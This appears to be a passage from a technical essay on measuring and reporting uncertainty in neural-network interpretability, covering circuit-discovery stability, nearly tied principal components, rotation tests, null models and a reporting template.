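The network doesn't determine which values of p are most likely. If we draw the angle of rotation uniformly between 0 and 90 degrees, p is greater than 1 in two-thirds of the draws, compared with only half if we draw p itself uniformly between 0 and 2. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) cites a proof that this kind of assumption about the distribution still affects the results however much data we collect. The paper therefore allows every possible distribution over the rotations and reports only results that hold for all of them, such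 as the bounds.

The computation this approach needs grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Chemists face the same ambiguity when they separate the overlapping signals of a mixture, and *Exploring the effects of Lx-norm penalty terms in multivariate curve resolution methods* (2019) maps the "area of feasible solutions" with a grid search. Two components leave only two free numbers, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points. But the rotations of a large model's residual stream have millions of free parameters, so a grid is impossible. Random draws rarely reach the extremes in so many dimensions, so they would give bounds that are too narrow.

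Circuits can be easier to report on, because the set of answers is sometimes small enough to list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two nodes, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output is true if either node is true. A alone explains the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does B. We can't choose by preferring the smaller circuit, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. At this stage, the method should report that either node is enough.

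An experiment can then shrink the set. If we force A to be true when X is false, the output becomes true, but the circuit that contains only B predicts false. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit that contains only A, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. The paper proves that if some explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the candidates.

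### Measuring how much the answer varies

When we can't list the valid answers, we can run the method many times and see how much its answer moves. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, designed a tool of this kind for independent component analysis. It repeats the analysis from different starting points or on resampled data, and then groups similar components into clusters. Tight clusters are reliable, and components that belong to no tight cluster are not. Each cluster receives a score,

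stability = average similarity within the cluster − average similarity to components outside it

which is close to 1 for a compact and well-separated cluster.

stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm* distinguishes uncertainty due to the algorithm, which different starting points reveal, from uncertainty due to limited data, which resampling reveals. A related tool by Hyvärinen, *ISCTEST*, checks whether components recur across datasets more consistently than chance would allow. The studies that compared sparse autoencoders across seeds measured stability in a similar way.

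The most detailed measurements for circuits come from Méloux and colleagues, who examined a family of fast methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of each edge. They ran EAP-IG, one of the most popular of these methods, on three language models with up to about a billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit.

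| Change to the data | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Resampling did more damage than new prompts, which is odd. This may be because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and repeats fill the remaining places. The last row also leaves out one of the three tasks, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

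The method's settings mattered even more in some cases. In one test, the model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the method, which differed in how they combined scores across prompts and what they put in place of deleted activations, produced circuits that disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, but they shared only three, an overlap of 0.086.

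Part of this variation comes from the network itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2, it varied across prompts by about half its average size. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They also point out that instability doesn't prove the right answer is undefined, since noise could cause it too.

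Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that both explanations are partly true. EAP-IG changes the input gradually from one prompt to another and multiplies an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step, and its circuits are at least as stable under resampling. Better estimation therefore removes some of the variation.

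Rephrasing a prompt often changes which circuit the model uses. In GPT-2, the circuits for different verb-agreement templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. Reporting two circuits and when each applies would be more accurate than pooling them.

A method can also decline to answer. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap any circuit-finding method in a voting procedure. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run the method on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component is "in" if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, "out" if it is missing from more than a share τ, and undecided otherwise. With high confidence, no "in" or "out" verdict would change after adding, removing or replacing up to r examples, where

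r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

If p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. Each run then uses only about a tenth of the data, and the method has to run many times. Leaving out the undecided components made the circuits up to 80% smaller and often more accurate.

### Nearly tied directions

Trained networks rarely have exact symmetries in their activations, but near-symmetries are common. Suppose we run principal component analysis on 1,000 samples of three-dimensional activations whose true variances along the three main directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) are 5, 2.00 and 1.95. The second and third directions are well defined in principle, but the activations spread only 1.3% further along the second than along the third, so sampling noise can easily hide the difference.

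Climate scientists have the same problem with patterns of temperature or air pressure. North, Bell and Cahalan warned that the shape of a pattern varies greatly between samples when its eigenvalue is close to a neighbouring one. Their rule of thumb estimates the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ from N independent samples:

error ≈ λ√(2/N)

The sampling error of the second eigenvalue is 2 × √(2/1000) ≈ 0.09, which is larger than the gap of 0.05. *On sampling errors in empirical orthogonal functions* (2005) calls eigenvalues with overlapping errors "effective multiplets" and advises against keeping only some members of such a group. We should therefore report one direction and one plane here.

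The Davis–Kahan theorem explains why the plane is safe even though its axes are not. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle between a true direction and its estimate satisfies

sin(angle) ≤ 2 × (error in the covariance matrix) ÷ (gap to the nearest other eigenvalue)

For a group of d directions, the bound grows by at most a factor of √d, but only gaps to eigenvalues *outside* the group count. If the error in the covariance matrix is 0.25, a plausible figure for 1,000 samples, the bounds are:

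| | Relevant gap | Bound on the sine |
|---|---|---|
| First direction | 3 | 0.17 |
| Second direction | 0.05 | 10 |
| Plane of the second and third | 3 | 0.24 |

A sine can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't constrain the error in the second direction. If the data are Gaussian, we can calculate the typical errors for 1,000 samples directly. The first direction is usually off by about 3 degrees, and the plane tilts by the same amount because it is perpendicular to the first direction. The estimated second direction is barely better than a guess. It is more than 30 degrees off about half the time, while a direction picked at random within the plane would be more than 45 degrees off half the time.

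North's rule needs care with language models. Neighbouring tokens are related, so 1,000 tokens count for fewer than 1,000 independent samples. A large model may also have hundreds of eigenvalues that fall off smoothly, each within the error of the next. The rule would then merge almost all of them into one uninformative block. *Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* (2024) uses a more formal test of whether eigenvalues are equal, and reports a set of answers when the evidence supports equality.

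The same reasoning applies to other methods. If a rotation changes a method's score by less than the score varies from sample to sample, we can't determine from the data which rotated version to report.

### Stable answers can still be arbitrary

Suppose nodes A and B are exact copies, and a circuit-finding method always keeps A because it checks them in the same order every time. The voting procedure of *Certified Circuits* would mark A "in" and B "out", even though only the checking order distinguishes them.

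Methods that work with directions can make the same mistake. When standard software splits an identity matrix into rank-one pieces, it normally returns the coordinate axes on every run, although any other set of perpendicular axes would work equally well. Using more seeds or more data won't reveal that the choice is arbitrary, because neither affects which axes the software returns.

We can reveal it by changing the coordinates ourselves:

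1. Apply a known symmetry to the network, such as a random rotation of the residual stream after folding in the normalisation gains.
2. Check that the outputs stay the same, apart from rounding error.
3. Run the method on both versions with the same data, settings and seed.
4. Undo the rotation in the second answer and compare it with the first.

A method M should satisfy M(gθ) = gM(θ), where θ is the weights and g is the symmetry. Software that returns the coordinate axes for the identity matrix fails this test. Rotating the identity by 53 degrees leaves it unchanged, so the software returns the same axes again. Undoing the rotation then puts those axes 53 degrees away from the first answer, which leaves two answers that fit the network equally well.

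Principal component analysis passes the test for the variances 5, 2.00 and 1.95, because all three directions rotate with the data. We therefore need both kinds of test:

| | Resample the data | Rotate and rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of an identity matrix | Same answer | Different answer |
| Second principal component | Different answer | Same answer |

For a method with random starting values, such as a sparse autoencoder, the answer may change even without a rotation, so the useful comparison is between the change after a rotation and the ordinary change between seeds. Passing the rotation test doesn't prove that an answer is unique. A method that always used the activation of the first token in its dataset as its first axis would pass, even though that choice is still arbitrary.

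If the network privileges its axes, we should expect a method's answer to change when they are rotated. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched the units of an image classifier to visual concepts such as lamps and bicycle wheels. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, after the nonlinearity. A later layer could undo this rotation exactly, so the network could still classify images equally well. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The layer's original units therefore matched these concepts much better than random directions did. In the residual stream, a similar drop would need another explanation, such as the influence of the Adam optimizer.

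### Null models and the wording of claims

An answer can pass both tests and still reveal nothing about what the network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some gave positive results by chance.

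*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar problems and that researchers should treat their findings as statistical estimates. They should report the uncertainty and compare each finding with null models, which are networks that lack the mechanism in question. With B null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

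Twenty null models are enough to reach 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tested this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The test measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

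The paper lists random rotations of the residual stream among its least demanding null models. They are a good control for a method that labels individual coordinates, but they are no use for an ordinary linear probe, because its weights can rotate to match and its score would stay the same.

Researchers also have to word their conclusions to fit the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims into three levels. The lowest is about correlation, such as whether some activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The next is about intervention, such as whether changing those activations makes refusals more common. The highest is counterfactual, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if those activations had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher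 one.

In a review of 186 claims from 50 papers, researchers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to loose vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Verbs such as "encodes" can sound causal even when the experiment measured only a correlation.

Joshi and colleagues borrow a second idea from causal representation learning, which studies when data can reveal the hidden variables behind them. The idea is that different uses can tolerate different ambiguities. A linear classifier works in any basis, because its weights can adapt to any invertible change. Steering may need only the right subspace, whereas editing one fact in a model requires the individual elements. They offer this as a proposal and call for experiments to find out how much each task needs. If they are right, a report of "one direction and one plane" may be enough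 for steering a model but too little for editing it.

### A reporting template

A report can cover all this in a few lines. Here is one for the principal component example, assuming the activations come from a three-dimensional part of a residual stream.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Along which directions do the activations vary most? |
| Evidence | 1,000 independent samples |
| Known symmetries | Any rotation of the stream |
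| Determined | One direction and the plane perpendicular to it, each to within about 3 degrees |
| Not determined | Any direction inside the plane |
| Convention used | None, because the report gives no axes for the plane |
| Effect of resampling | Small for the first direction and the plane; large for axes inside the plane |
| Rotate and rerun | The answer rotates with the network |
| Null model | Not yet tested |
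| Strongest claim | A description of how the activations vary, with no claim about what they cause or mean |

More data could change the fifth row. With 320,000 independent samples, the error in the second eigenvalue would fall to 0.005, a tenth of the gap, and the typical error in the second direction to about 4 degrees. We could then report three directions, but we would still need an intervention to find out whether the network uses any of them.
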